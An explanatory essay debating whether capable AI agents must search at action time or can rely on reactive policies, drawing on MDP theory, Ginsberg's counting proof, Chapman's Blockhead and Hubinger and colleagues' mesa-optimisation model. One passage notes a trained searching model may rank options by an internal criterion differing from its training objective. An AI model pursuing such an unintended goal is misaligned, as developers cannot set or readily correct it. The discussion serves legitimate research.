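# Whether Long, Novel Action Sequences Require Search: The Argument Against Reactive Policies

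## Action sequences, policies and search

The argument against reactive policies in artificial intelligence holds that a system must search for its actions, rather than rely on stored responses, to carry out long, unfamiliar tasks. A task of many steps allows so many action sequences that no learner could store them all, or encounter more than a small fraction of them in training. Some researchers conclude that a capable system has to compare possible futures when it acts. Others reply that a system that observes its situation before every step needs to know only the next step, however long the task is. A third view is that the search happens during training, and the finished system keeps only the results. The dispute concerns trained systems such as game programs, robots and language-model agents. It is partly about terminology, because the parties sometimes use "policy", "novel" and "search"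 differently.

### Actions, states and goals

An agent is anything that acts toward a goal, and an action is one choice it makes at one step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on learning from reward, gives examples of actions as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor and as large as deciding to go to graduate school. The number of steps in a task therefore depends partly on who describes it, so making breakfast can be one action or several hundred.

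A state describes the present situation in enough detail to choose the next action well. In *State Spaces*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) give the example of a video game on a grid, where the agent moves one square at a time, burns a unit of fuel with each move and has to collect four coins. The state consists of the agent's position, its remaining fuel and, for each coin, whether the agent has collected it. The state doesn't include the agent's route because the route doesn't affect what can happen next. A state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, a requirement Sutton and Barto call the Markov property.

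Agents often see less than the full state. In *Agent Design Space*, Poole and Mackworth point out that a delivery robot looking down a corridor cannot tell who is behind the doors, and it may need to remember where it was a second ago to work out where it is now. The agent's memory can then form part of the state.

A goal is a condition that some states satisfy. In the coin game, the goal might be for the agent to have all four coins and stand on a particular square, with any amount of fuel. Reinforcement learning, the subject of Sutton and Barto's book, expresses goals as a numerical reward that the agent tries to maximize over the long run.

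A task's horizon is the number of steps over which actions must be coordinated for it to succeed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure it by the fewest effective actions an optimal policy would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight such actions, from the first search to the checkout. A simple errand remains a short-horizon task even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at the same point.

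Poole and Mackworth use the similar phrase "planning horizon" for how far ahead an agent looks when it decides. A dog that comes when called looks ahead to its reward, but presumably not several months ahead, and some agents do not look ahead at all. The debate over reactive policies is about whether a task with a long horizon needs an agent with a long planning horizon.

### Plans and policies

The simplest way to carry out a long task is to fix the whole sequence of actions in advance and then execute it, which engineers call an "open loop" plan. This works when the effect of every action is completely predictable. When it isn't, the same plan run twice from the same starting point can lead to different states, so the plan has to be a map from states to actions, called a "feedback plan" (LaValle, 2020, *A Plan and Its Execution*). For example, a driver who misses a turn can no longer rely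 on a list of turns but can still follow signposts. A feedback plan also helps when everything is predictable except the starting point, because it gives an action for every state (LaValle, *Motivation*).

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or for each state and goal. Sutton and Barto, in *Introduction*, compare it to what psychologists call stimulus–response rules. They add that a policy may be a simple lookup table or involve "extensive computation such as a search process". The term therefore does not specify how the action is chosen.

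A reactive policy is a policy that maps its input directly to an action, without comparing possible futures when it acts. Control engineers use "reactive" more loosely. *Closed-loop Motion Planning & Control*, a set of course notes, applies the word to every control law that depends on the current state. By that standard, a chess program that examines millions of positions before each move would be reactive, because its move depends on the current position on the board. The argument against reactive policies does not apply to such a program.

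Many current systems for long tasks fall between a fixed plan and a policy that observes before every step. *PACE* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy issues a chunk of several actions and observes the result only after the agent has executed them all. It then issues the next chunk. Calls to the underlying model take a lot of computation, and observing less often reduces the number of calls. *PACE* proposes a method that lets the policy choose how many actions to execute before observing again.

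### Counting action sequences

If an agent chooses among b actions at each of T steps, each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by b, so there are b^T in all. With ten actions, there are 100 sequences of two steps, 1,000 of three steps, and 10^50 of 50 steps. Weisenberger, in *How many atoms are there in the world?*, estimates that the Earth contains about 1.33 × 10^50 atoms, so storing every 50-step sequence would take about three quarters of them, even at one atom per sequence.

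Most of these sequences fail. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) gives a small example in which five steps with two feasible options each make 2^5, or 32, sequences, and only two of them form a coherent plan. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes an artificial task at the extreme, where exactly one sequence succeeds and the agent learns nothing until the end. With b actions available at each of T steps, a blind guess has a 1 in b^T chance of succeeding, so the agent needs b^T attempts on average. With ten actions and 50 steps, that would take about 3 × 10^33 years at a billion attempts a second.

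That figure depends heavily on the agent getting no feedback along the way. The same study has a version in which landmarks divide the task into segments that the agent can solve one at a time. If the 50 steps fall into ten segments of five, each segment needs about 100,000 guesses and the whole task about a million, which a computer can make quickly. The formula b^T correctly counts the possible sequences, but an agent that sees the state and picks one action at a time may never need to distinguish among them.

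### Three meanings of "novel"

The argument combines this count with the claim that long tasks are novel and so no stored response will fit them. "Novel" can mean at least three things here.

"Novel" can mean that nobody has performed this exact sequence before. Nearly every long sequence is novel in that sense, including routine ones. A man who makes breakfast tomorrow will almost certainly not repeat the exact hand and eye movements of any earlier morning, even though the cupboard, the bowl and the milk carton are all familiar to him.

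Novelty can also mean that the agent has never visited this state. Poole and Mackworth point out that thirty yes-or-no facts can distinguish more than a billion states, and that a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible versions. A program that reads handwritten digits therefore works almost entirely on images it has never met. It has to generalise from the images it learned from to new ones, using features such as line segments. A lookup table therefore cannot handle new states, but new states do not by themselves require search.

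The remaining sense is combinatorial novelty, where each part may be familiar but the combination is new. Familiar steps can fail in combination because the state left by an earlier step determines whether a later one is possible. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can fetch a bottle and can pour from one, but may fail to do one after the other because a good grasp for fetching may be the wrong grasp for pouring.

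The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "novel". The b^T count shows that the sequences are new, but that alone is no obstacle to a policy that chooses actions based on the current state. Whether reactive policies fail in unvisited states, or when familiar skills must be combined, depends on how well particular learners generalise, so it can be settled by experiments but not by counting sequences.

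### What counts as search

Search means generating several candidate actions or plans at the time of acting, evaluating their consequences and choosing among them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a simple form that roboticists call shooting. The program samples action plans at random, predicts how well each would turn out and keeps the one with the highest score. The cross-entropy method (CEM) refines this by sampling further batches of plans that resemble the best so far. Random sampling scales poorly to long plans with many possible actions, so the program can also start from the actions a trained policy suggests and search for better ones by sampling variations around them.

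Reactive choice and search are best seen as the ends of a range. A thermostat is at the reactive end. Poole and Mackworth write one out in full, with a set response for each of the six combinations of heater state (off or heating) and room temperature (cold, comfortable or hot). The thermostat heats if the room is cold, switches the heater off if it is hot, and changes nothing if it is comfortable. Depth-first tree search is at the other end. A program follows one line of possible moves as far as it goes, backs up to the last fork, tries the next branch, and continues this way through the tree.

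In an online exchange headed *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, Ivan Vendrov describes a scale between those two extremes, based on how many candidates a process considers before it returns one. Having a goal does not change a system's place on this scale. A thermostat considers no alternatives, yet it can compare the actual temperature with the desired one and act on the difference, as Vendrov observes in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, the essay that prompted the exchange.

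Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* describes some intermediate cases. A guided missile can use a simple model of the world to track its target but steer by explicit formulas, without trying out other courses. A chess program evaluates many moves before playing one, and Demski separates two jobs it does. As a "selection" process, it can examine any option, drop it and examine another, and only the final choice matters. As a "control" process, it gets a single path through the actual game, and every move changes which moves are available later. Demski writes that the strongest controllers people know how to build have a search inside them.

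A newer system in the middle of the range is hard to label. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that receives a camera image of the present scene and an image of the goal. One network proposes an action, a second predicts the state that would follow, and the two alternate until they have a sequence of five actions. The controller executes the sequence, takes a new image and repeats the process. It predicts only one future at a time, so it has no alternatives to compare. Du and colleagues call this "search-free planning", which fits Sutton and Barto's use of "planning" for any way of deciding that considers future situations before they occur. On four simulated control tasks, the controller succeeded in 86.8% of trials, against 78.0% for the best of the rival planners that did search, and it planned between 1.9 and 16.5 times as fast as one of those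 rivals. The goals were at most 75 steps ahead. The controller meets the definition of a reactive policy, even though it predicts future states before acting.

Some people reject counting candidates altogether. Another participant in the exchange with Vendrov defines a general search process as anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Under this definition, listing actions and checking each one is just the crudest method, "brute force". The participant adds that people who solve hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agrees that people work this way and concludes that their reasoning is not very search-like.

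Another commenter objects that the broad definition would include lookup tables, and seemingly every other way of solving a problem. Vendrov's own counterexample is Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard procedure for solving linear equations, which computes the answer directly without trying wrong ones. The reply is that the definition excludes methods that solve only a small number of problems. This rules out small tables, but a hypothetical table large enough to cover a broad class of problems would still meet the definition, even though it does nothing people would ordinarily call searching.

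Whether a real system counts as searching depends on the definition of search. AlphaZero, a game program from DeepMind, combines a tree search with a neural network that suggests moves. Vendrov expected that the network alone does not search. Another commenter was sure that it does, and the two agreed that they were probably using different definitions. The narrow definition is more useful for asking whether long tasks require search, because under the broad one, any system that can solve many kinds of problems searches almost by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

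A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained model that searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimisation. It defines an optimiser by what goes on inside the system, so a bottle cap does not count, because it keeps water in very well but runs no search. AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, care whether a model searches because a model that does must rank its options by some internal criterion. Developers do not set that criterion directly, and it may differ from the one they trained the model on.

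## The case that capable learners must search

In the first half of the twentieth century, many American psychologists explained a sequence of movements as a chain of reflexes, in which the sensation from one movement triggers the next. Karl Lashley argued against this view in 1951. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) lists his main grounds, which are that people can keep moving when their sensory feedback is interrupted, that some sequences run too fast for feedback from one movement to start the next, and that people's slips suggest they have already prepared what comes later. *A Dynamical Model of Hierarchical Selection and Coordination in Speech Planning* notes that Lashley also pointed to how freely the same units combine in different orders, so that no unit has a fixed successor. He concluded that the brain prepares a plan in which larger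 units contain smaller ones. Some sequences need no such plan. In *The Comparative Psychology of Serially Organized Behavior*, Terrace describes a driver who gets back to a hotel by making seven turns, each at a different landmark. The driver needs only seven links between a landmark and a turn, because each correct turn leads to the next landmark. Lashley's evidence shows that people prepare sequences in advance, but not that they compare several before choosing one, so the case for search needs other grounds.

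### The argument in steps

The strongest form of the argument is based on the number of situations rather than the number of action sequences, so it also applies to a policy that observes the state before every step.

1. A capable agent has to carry out long tasks in so many different situations that it meets most of them for the first time when it acts.
2. These situations have so little in common that each needs its own policy.
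3. Training can put only a limited amount of information into the agent, far less than it would take to specify good actions for every situation separately.
4. The agent must therefore work out what to do once it is in the situation.
5. For many of these tasks no direct calculation gives the answer, so working it out means searching.

Conclusion: a capable agent must search when it acts.

The argument needs the fifth step because methods such as Gauss–Jordan elimination work out new answers without searching. Soares makes a related claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, but it concerns how capable systems behave, not whether they search internally.

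### Ginsberg's counting proof

In the 1980s several AI researchers proposed working out a robot's response to every situation in advance, so that the robot could look up what to do. Marcel Schoppers called this a universal plan. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that such a plan would usually be too large to build, even if working it out took no effort. He compared the number of possible plans with the number of circuits that could carry them out. Schoppers and David Chapman both replied to his argument.

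Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings determine the right action, so the robot can be in 2^n situations. It also has some number a of primitive actions, each of which it can take or not take, so there are 2^a possible responses to each situation. A universal plan picks one response for every situation, which makes (2^a)^(2^n) possible plans. With two sensors and one action, there are four situations and 16 plans. With five sensors and one action, there are 2^32 plans, or more than four billion.

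A circuit consists of gates, each with two inputs and one output. Two yes-or-no inputs can combine in four ways, and a gate can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^4, or 16, types of gate. A designer with g gates can choose their types in 16^g ways. The designer must then connect 2g + a inputs: two for each gate and one for each action. Each input can come from any of the g gates or n sensors, so there are (g + n)^(2g + a) ways to make the connections. The number of circuits with g gates is therefore at most

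16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a).

Each circuit carries out only one plan, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have a circuit. In the simplest case, a = 1, the robot decides only whether to act. Taking logarithms to base 2, the condition becomes

4g + (2g + 1) × log2(g + n) ≥ 2^n.

For n = 20, the right-hand side is 1,048,576, and g must be about 31,000. For n = 60, the right-hand side is about 1.15 × 10^18, and g must be about 10^16. Each extra sensor nearly doubles the number of gates. Sixty sensors is not many, since even a 28-by-28-pixel image needs 784.

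These figures hold for typical plans, not just the worst ones. With 20 sensors, all the circuits of up to 30,000 gates together implement fewer than one in 2^36,000 of the possible plans. Ginsberg adds that accepting approximate actions, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, doesn't help much. Even a circuit that decides only whether to act needs exponentially many gates.

The proof concerns plans picked at random from all possible plans, so Ginsberg also has to argue that plans for real tasks resemble them. In one of his examples, a chess player attacks the opponent's queen, expecting it to move to a certain square and allow checkmate in a few moves. If the opponent leaves the queen where it is, the player can capture it and work out the rest later. But a universal plan must contain an answer to every combination of replies, good and bad. Ginsberg also points out that moving one piece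 by a single square can change which move is best, so the answers for similar positions may have little in common.

Ginsberg's other example responds to one of Schoppers's. Schoppers had imagined a baby wandering among a robot's blocks and knocking them over, and argued that a robot in such an unpredictable place should have its responses ready. Ginsberg imagines trying to stack two blocks while the baby keeps moving the first one. After putting it back a couple of times, he might carry both blocks at once, place the second block first and hope the baby leaves it alone, or shut the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on where the baby is and even whose baby it is, because he can discipline his own child more effectively than someone else's. A plan that covers all this must account for many more facts than the positions of the blocks.

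Both examples make it plausible that good behaviour depends on many details, but neither shows that it depends on them in a patternless way, as the proof requires. Ginsberg accepts that a particular plan could be far smaller than the average, since a sensor might in principle report "You should take action 1 now." In one such case he discusses, a robot has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! (362,880) ways. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, nevertheless built a universal plan for the task by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg objects that these sensors had already done the difficult part. The example also shows that the size of a plan depends heavily on how the system describes its situation.

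Ginsberg limits his claim in other ways. He does not object to preparing for all reasonably likely events, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones." He thinks approximate universal plans suit walking and video games, where fast reactions matter more than thought. He also accepts a plan in which one of the stored actions is to start planning. He concludes that an agent needs "some amount of inference at run time", and inference is broader than search.

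Ginsberg himself points out that the same count might seem to prove planning impossible, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He answers that people solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that a machine might copy their methods as long as the world is reasonably predictable. This is a large concession. A planning program of a million bits can produce at most about 2^1,000,000 different plans however long it runs, and with 20 sensors that is a negligible fraction of the 2^1,048,576 possible ones. If the right actions followed no pattern, a searching agent would fail as badly as a reactive one.

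Search has one advantage over a fixed circuit, which is that it can reuse the same gates. The proof therefore supports search only if real tasks have correct plans that a short program can compute slowly but no small circuit can compute in a single pass. Identifying such a task requires proofs about particular planning problems, because counting alone cannot do it.

### Dividing the work between training and acting

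In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask whether it is more efficient to do the work of finding good actions during training or at the time of acting. They measure this work in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so ten bits pick out one policy in 1,024. They also published the argument as an online post, where one reader asked how to count halvings in gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps. The reader suggested using the fraction of all possible settings of those numbers that perform at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in 1,024 does, training has supplied ten bits.

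In their model, an environment consists of N instances, which could be N different mazes. Training has P bits to spend. It can use f(x) of them to build a learned algorithm that does x bits of searching of its own whenever it faces an instance. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuning the algorithm's responses to particular instances. The model assumes that each instance needs a completely distinct policy, so tuning for one instance does nothing for the rest, and each gets an equal share of (P − f(x))/N. The search, by contrast, contributes its full x bits to whichever instance the agent meets. The total for each instance is

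(P − f(x))/N + x,

and training chooses the x that makes this total largest. Another bit of search is worth having as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training, because the agent can use it in all N instances.

The paper doesn't specify f. For illustration, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search uses more of P than the one before.

| Instances (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Cost of building it (f(x)) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
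|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, search adds almost nothing. With 1,000 instances, tuning alone would supply only ten bits for each, while a search procedure that uses up the whole training budget supplies 100. The best x would be higher, but reaching it would take more bits than training has. For any fixed x, the tuning term shrinks toward zero as N grows, and the total approaches x. The agent's limited computing power restricts x, as do some training methods that penalise computing time and so favour preparing answers in advance.

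Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the model with evolution. They argue that evolution has to spread its tuning of plants over a very wide range of conditions, so their responses stay simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out some of their behaviour on the spot, and people do this well enough to cope with surroundings their ancestors never encountered.

The model gives a reason to expect more search as environments become more varied. It doesn't show that search is necessary, since the best solution for 100 instances still gets more from tuning than from search. It also doesn't show that search will be enough. If each of the 1,000 instances needed 200 bits to solve, an agent with this budget would fail however training allocated it.

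In the model, f measures how hard it is to build a search procedure. It depends on how much searching the procedure does but not on the environment, on the grounds that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, called this false for anything less idealised than AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. Real searchers, including people, rely on knowledge of their surroundings, and training has to supply that knowledge. Many hard computing problems become easy when they have a particular structure. For example, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if all the connections are one-way and never form a loop. A search procedure can exploit such a fact only if it has been built in.

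Hubinger and colleagues agreed that f varies with the environment, but suspected that environments differ much more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard it is to build an optimiser. Their revised footnote describes f as "relatively independent" of the environment. Shah replied that he had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the exchange ended without either side giving evidence.

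The disagreement matters because the result can reverse. Suppose each bit of search requires c bits of knowledge about every instance, so that f(x) = cNx. The total is then P/N + (1 − c)x. If c is greater than 1, the best amount of search is zero, however many instances there are.

Shah still expected advanced systems to search, but for a different reason. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed there was a 70% chance that artificial general intelligence would be a mesa-optimiser if it arrived within two decades by essentially current techniques. He thought gradient descent was too simple and inefficient for sophisticated learning, so training would have to produce a model that could do that learning itself.

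### Search as a short description

Hubinger and colleagues give a second argument, which applies even without a large number of instances. Training methods tend to favour simple models, and a search procedure can be a very compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Their example is a system that receives a maze and has to output a path through it. If the maze is long enough, a general method for finding paths takes less space to write down than a list of every turn. Training that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a system that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one.

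Each choice between left and right takes one bit to record. A 4,000-bit path-finding program is longer than the list of turns for a route with 1,000 such junctions, but shorter than the list for a route with 10,000.

A short method need not involve search, however. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls are all connected to the outer boundary. This one-line rule determines each step from what the walker can touch, without comparing routes. The case for search is stronger when the task demands the shortest path, because the rule often produces a longer one, or when some walls are detached, because the rule can then fail. A preference for short descriptions is a reason to expect general methods, but it favours search only where search is the shortest method that works well enough.

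The compression argument also holds only if the instances have something in common. Hubinger and colleagues say the effect should be greatest for tasks with varied details but shared high-level features, such as chess and Go. A classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing, because there is no general method to find. This requirement seems to conflict with the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. Both can hold only for tasks where the right actions differ completely between instances but the same method finds them.

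### Whether every instance needs its own policy

The argument depends mostly on the premise that each situation needs a completely distinct policy. N in the model is the number of policies that training must tune separately, which can be much smaller than the number of situations the agent could meet. If 1,000 mazes fall into ten families, and one policy solves every maze in a family, the table's row for ten instances applies. Training can then give each family almost 1,000 bits of tuning, so search is barely worth building.

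The reduction can be far larger when tasks consist of reusable parts. If a task has ten parts and each part comes in ten versions, there are 10^10 possible tasks but only 100 versions to learn. An agent that has learned them needs no new policy for a new combination, as long as it can handle each part independently. That condition fails when an early step affects a later one, as with the robot that has to fetch a bottle and then pour from it.

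Shared structure also reduces Ginsberg's figures. If the right action depends on only ten of the robot's 60 sensors, about 3,000 gates are enough for any plan, compared with the 10^16 that a typical 60-sensor plan needs.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is "somewhat vague". One environment might keep the same broad features while its details change at random, and another might contain two very different kinds of situation with little variation in each. It is unclear which has the larger N. They suggest holding all but one level of detail fixed and asking what happens as variety increases at that level. This makes the model consistent, but it doesn't give N for any real task.

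A reader of the online post thought the model predicted the wrong trend for language models. Developers first train these models on a large and varied body of text, and the models can then learn a particular task from little data. More variety makes this general training more worthwhile. The reader cited GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that handled many tasks with the same policy of predicting the next word. The reader tentatively concluded that such tasks break the assumption of completely distinct policies.

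Other tasks fit the assumption well. One participant in the online discussion claimed that heuristics could reach any level of performance, and another proposed a game as a counterexample. Two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string of text. After each turn, the computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, which is 256 bits that look random but are determined by the text. The first player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. There are only 1,024 ways to play from a given start, so a program that tries them all can play perfectly. Experience from earlier games helps very little, because nearly identical strings have unrelated hashes.

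The first participant accepted the example and said that they meant the claim only for "realistic" tasks, which they did not yet know how to define.

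## The case that a policy that sees the state need not search

*On the Size of Reactive Plans* points out that a classical planner generates a complete sequence of actions leading to the goal, whereas a universal plan decides only the next action. A universal plan therefore needs an action for each state, and its size depends on the number of states and on how simple a rule can cover them.

### Crossing a grid

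Suppose a robot has to cross a grid of 100 by 100 squares from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, moving one square at a time. A shortest route consists of 99 moves right and 99 moves up, in any order, so the number of shortest routes is

198! / (99! × 99!) ≈ 2.3 × 10^58.

The grid has only 10,000 squares, and the robot's position is the whole state. A table with one of four moves for each square takes 2,500 bytes. The robot doesn't need the table, because a one-line rule works from any square on a grid of any size: move right, or move up if at the right-hand edge.

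The robot could also toss a coin to choose between right and up until it reaches an edge, and then follow the edge to the corner. Every run still takes 198 moves, but the chance that two runs follow the same route is about 1 in 10^47. Each run is almost certainly a new sequence of moves, although every decision in it is routine.

If the grid has walls, the one-line rule may get stuck. A 2,500-byte table can still hold a correct move for every square from which the goal is reachable. Somebody has to fill in the table, but they can do it without examining the routes one by one.

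### Why the current state is enough

The grid is a simple example of a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that with a finite number of states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so an agent that can see the state gains no advantage by also considering what happened earlier. This version of the theorem covers tasks with no fixed end, in which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a number γ between 0 and 1.

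The reason is that two histories ending in the same state leave the agent with the same options and the same prospects, so whatever is best after one is best after the other. The Bellman equation expresses this in terms of V*(s), the most reward an agent can expect from state s onward:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. If V*(s) were lower than the right-hand side, the agent could take the action with the highest value in the brackets, continue optimally and get more than the supposed maximum. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value in the brackets is therefore optimal, and those values don't depend on how the agent reached s.

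The finished policy doesn't need even the one-step lookahead in the equation, because its designer can calculate the values in advance, store the best action for each state, and discard the rest. One way to calculate the values is to start with a guess for every state and repeatedly replace each guess with the right-hand side of the equation. On the empty grid, with each move counted as one, 198 rounds give the exact distance from every square to the goal. That takes about eight million evaluations of single moves, compared with 2.3 × 10^58 routes.

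A deadline changes the result slightly, because the best action then depends on the time as well as the state. A robot with ten moves left might head for a large reward eight squares away, but with five moves left it should take a smaller one nearby. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the equations for this case. For a 198-step deadline on the grid, the table grows to about two million entries.

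The theorem answers the argument based on the number of sequences. It doesn't limit the size of the optimal policy or the work needed to compute it, which may include a search before every move. Ginsberg's proof is based on the number of situations, not sequences, so it needs a separate answer.

### Chapman's reply to Ginsberg

David Chapman and Phil Agre had built Pengi, a program that Ginsberg classed as an approximate universal plan. Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the counting proof shows only that an arbitrary function of many inputs needs an exponentially large circuit, which is not specific to action. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible because images have many pixels, and so would business data processing because companies have many records. Both are possible because the functions involved have a lot of structure. Many combinations of inputs never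 occur, and a system can sort the rest into categories with fairly little computation. Chapman saw every reason to expect similar structure in the relationship between perception and action.

He then wrote a program called Blockhead for the "fruitcake" problem, which Ginsberg had used as an example of a task too hard for universal plans. Chapman made the task slightly more general, so that Blockhead copies whichever stack of lettered blocks is furthest to the right. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, and it acts correctly in all 45! (about 10^56) possible arrangements of them.

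Blockhead's decisions come from a circuit of 152 gates. The circuit gets all its information about the scene through a few visual markers, which are pointers to places in the image. The visual system reports whether each marker is on a block, on the table or in empty space, what letter is on a marked block, and whether two markers are in the same place. The circuit can move a marker to another marker, a set distance in some direction, to the next object in that direction, or to an object with a given property, such as a block labelled "e". Its only physical action is to put one marked object on another. It copies a stack as follows:

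1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the bottom of that stack, and then jumps it to the right until there are no more stacks. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. It reads the letter there and puts a second marker on a block with the same letter.
3. It moves a third marker from that block to the top of the pile it is in. If the second and third markers are in the same place, the block is free. Otherwise, Blockhead moves the top block to a place on the table that a fourth marker keeps track of, and checks again.
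4. It puts the free block on the new stack, and a fifth marker keeps track of the top of that stack.
5. It moves the first marker up by one block. If the marker is now in empty space, the copy is finished. If not, Blockhead goes back to step 2.

A conventional planner would start from a list of which numbered block is on which, so it would treat every arrangement as a different situation. Blockhead ignores most of those differences. Ten blocks piled on the one it needs can be in any of 3,628,800 orders, but all that matters is that something is on top. Chapman writes that avoiding such irrelevant distinctions "collapses the state space."

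Chapman says Pengi isn't reactive because it doesn't always respond to the same sensor readings in the same way. Pengi and Blockhead both remember where their markers are, so two identical images of a half-finished stack can lead to different actions if the markers are in different places. Chapman cites John Tsotsos, who showed that certain visual tasks would need exponentially large circuits without memory or restrictions on the input, but that a little memory can reduce the circuit size to one proportional to the number of pixels. Blockhead still meets this report's definition of a reactive policy if its input includes the marker positions, because it never predicts and compares the results of different actions.

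Ginsberg had complained that Nilsson's solution to the same problem relied on sensors designed for that problem. Chapman's visual operations are much more general. He says that all of them except reading letters are independent of the task and compatible with what was known about the brain, and that colours could replace the letters. But the 152 gates don't include the visual system, which reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulation rather than from an image, so the figure isn't comparable with Ginsberg's gate counts. Chapman also worked out the method himself and built it into the circuit, so Blockhead is not evidence that a learner would find it.

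Chapman calls Blockhead "a trivial system that I wrote in one day to solve a trivial problem." It shows that a small circuit can solve a task with a huge number of possible arrangements, but not that most tasks are as simple as copying a stack. He accepts that Pengi is limited to one domain, does not improve with practice and cannot cope with certain kinds of novelty. He also writes that many tasks require making and using plans, although he thinks the planners of the time were a poor model of how people do this.

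*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) begins by distinguishing plans that give an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought Chapman's reply appeared to accept this distinction, although Chapman would object to the word "plan".

### Rules with variables

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Marcel Schoppers (1994) rejected Ginsberg's estimate because it assumes that the yes-or-no inputs are independent. In a world of blocks they are not, since a block on the table cannot also be on another block. He first recalculated the average size of a plan from the number of possible states, w, and found that it should grow in proportion to w/log w. This is still enormous, because a world with N blocks has about N^N states. The universal plans he examined, however, grew only as N^3. Going from 10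 blocks to 20 multiplies the number of states by about 10^16 but the size of such a plan by only about eight.

Schoppers attributes the difference to variables, which stand for objects that the agent identifies when it acts. Without variables, a plan needs one rule for moving block 7 off block 3, another for moving block 8 off block 3, and so on, for a total of 1,980 rules with 45 blocks. With variables, one rule is enough: if any block x is on the block y that you need, move x to the table. The agent has to look at the scene to identify x and y, but it doesn't have to predict the result of moving them.

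He also derived a formula for other kinds of task, in which the expected size of a plan with variables grows as

(w / log w)^(1/k), where k = log_p(p + (b − 1)v).

Here p is the number of conditions that must hold before an action, v is the number of those conditions that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable could stand for. If v is zero, k is 1 and there is no reduction. With three conditions, one new variable and ten possible objects, k is about 2.26. Ignoring constant factors, a plan of size 10^10 would then shrink to about 26,000.

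The saving depends on being able to treat different objects the same way. In Ginsberg's chess example, moving one piece by a square can change the best move, so a rule about "any piece x" may be wrong for most of the pieces it covers.

### Large state spaces, changing goals and hidden states

The grid has few states because only the robot's position changes. Suppose the robot must also collect 100 coins. Each coin is either collected or not, so there are now 10,000 × 2^100, or about 10^34, states. No table could hold an action for each. If the robot has enough fuel for 9,999 moves, a simple rule still succeeds, because sweeping the grid row by row collects every coin. If it has only enough fuel for the shortest route, the best next move may depend on the positions of all the remaining coins. The theorem guarantees that an optimal policy exists in both cases, but only in the first is there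 obviously one that can be written as a short rule.

A policy learned for so many states has to generalise, and it may rely on approximate values. According to Belomestny and colleagues, if an agent's estimate of the long-run value of each action is wrong by at most ε, choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of the achievable reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the loss can be up to 200 times the error in the estimates. A long horizon can therefore still affect a policy that doesn't need to store action sequences.

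The theorem also assumes a fixed reward. An agent that has to reach a different square each time needs a policy that takes both the state and the goal as input. The grid has 100 million pairs of a starting square and a goal, but a short rule covers them all: move horizontally to the goal's column, then vertically to the goal. Blockhead can handle changing goals because the stack it has to copy is in the scene, so it can read the next letter when it needs it. Other goals make the next action harder to work out. A chess player, for example, can't tell from a description of a winning position which move leads toward it.

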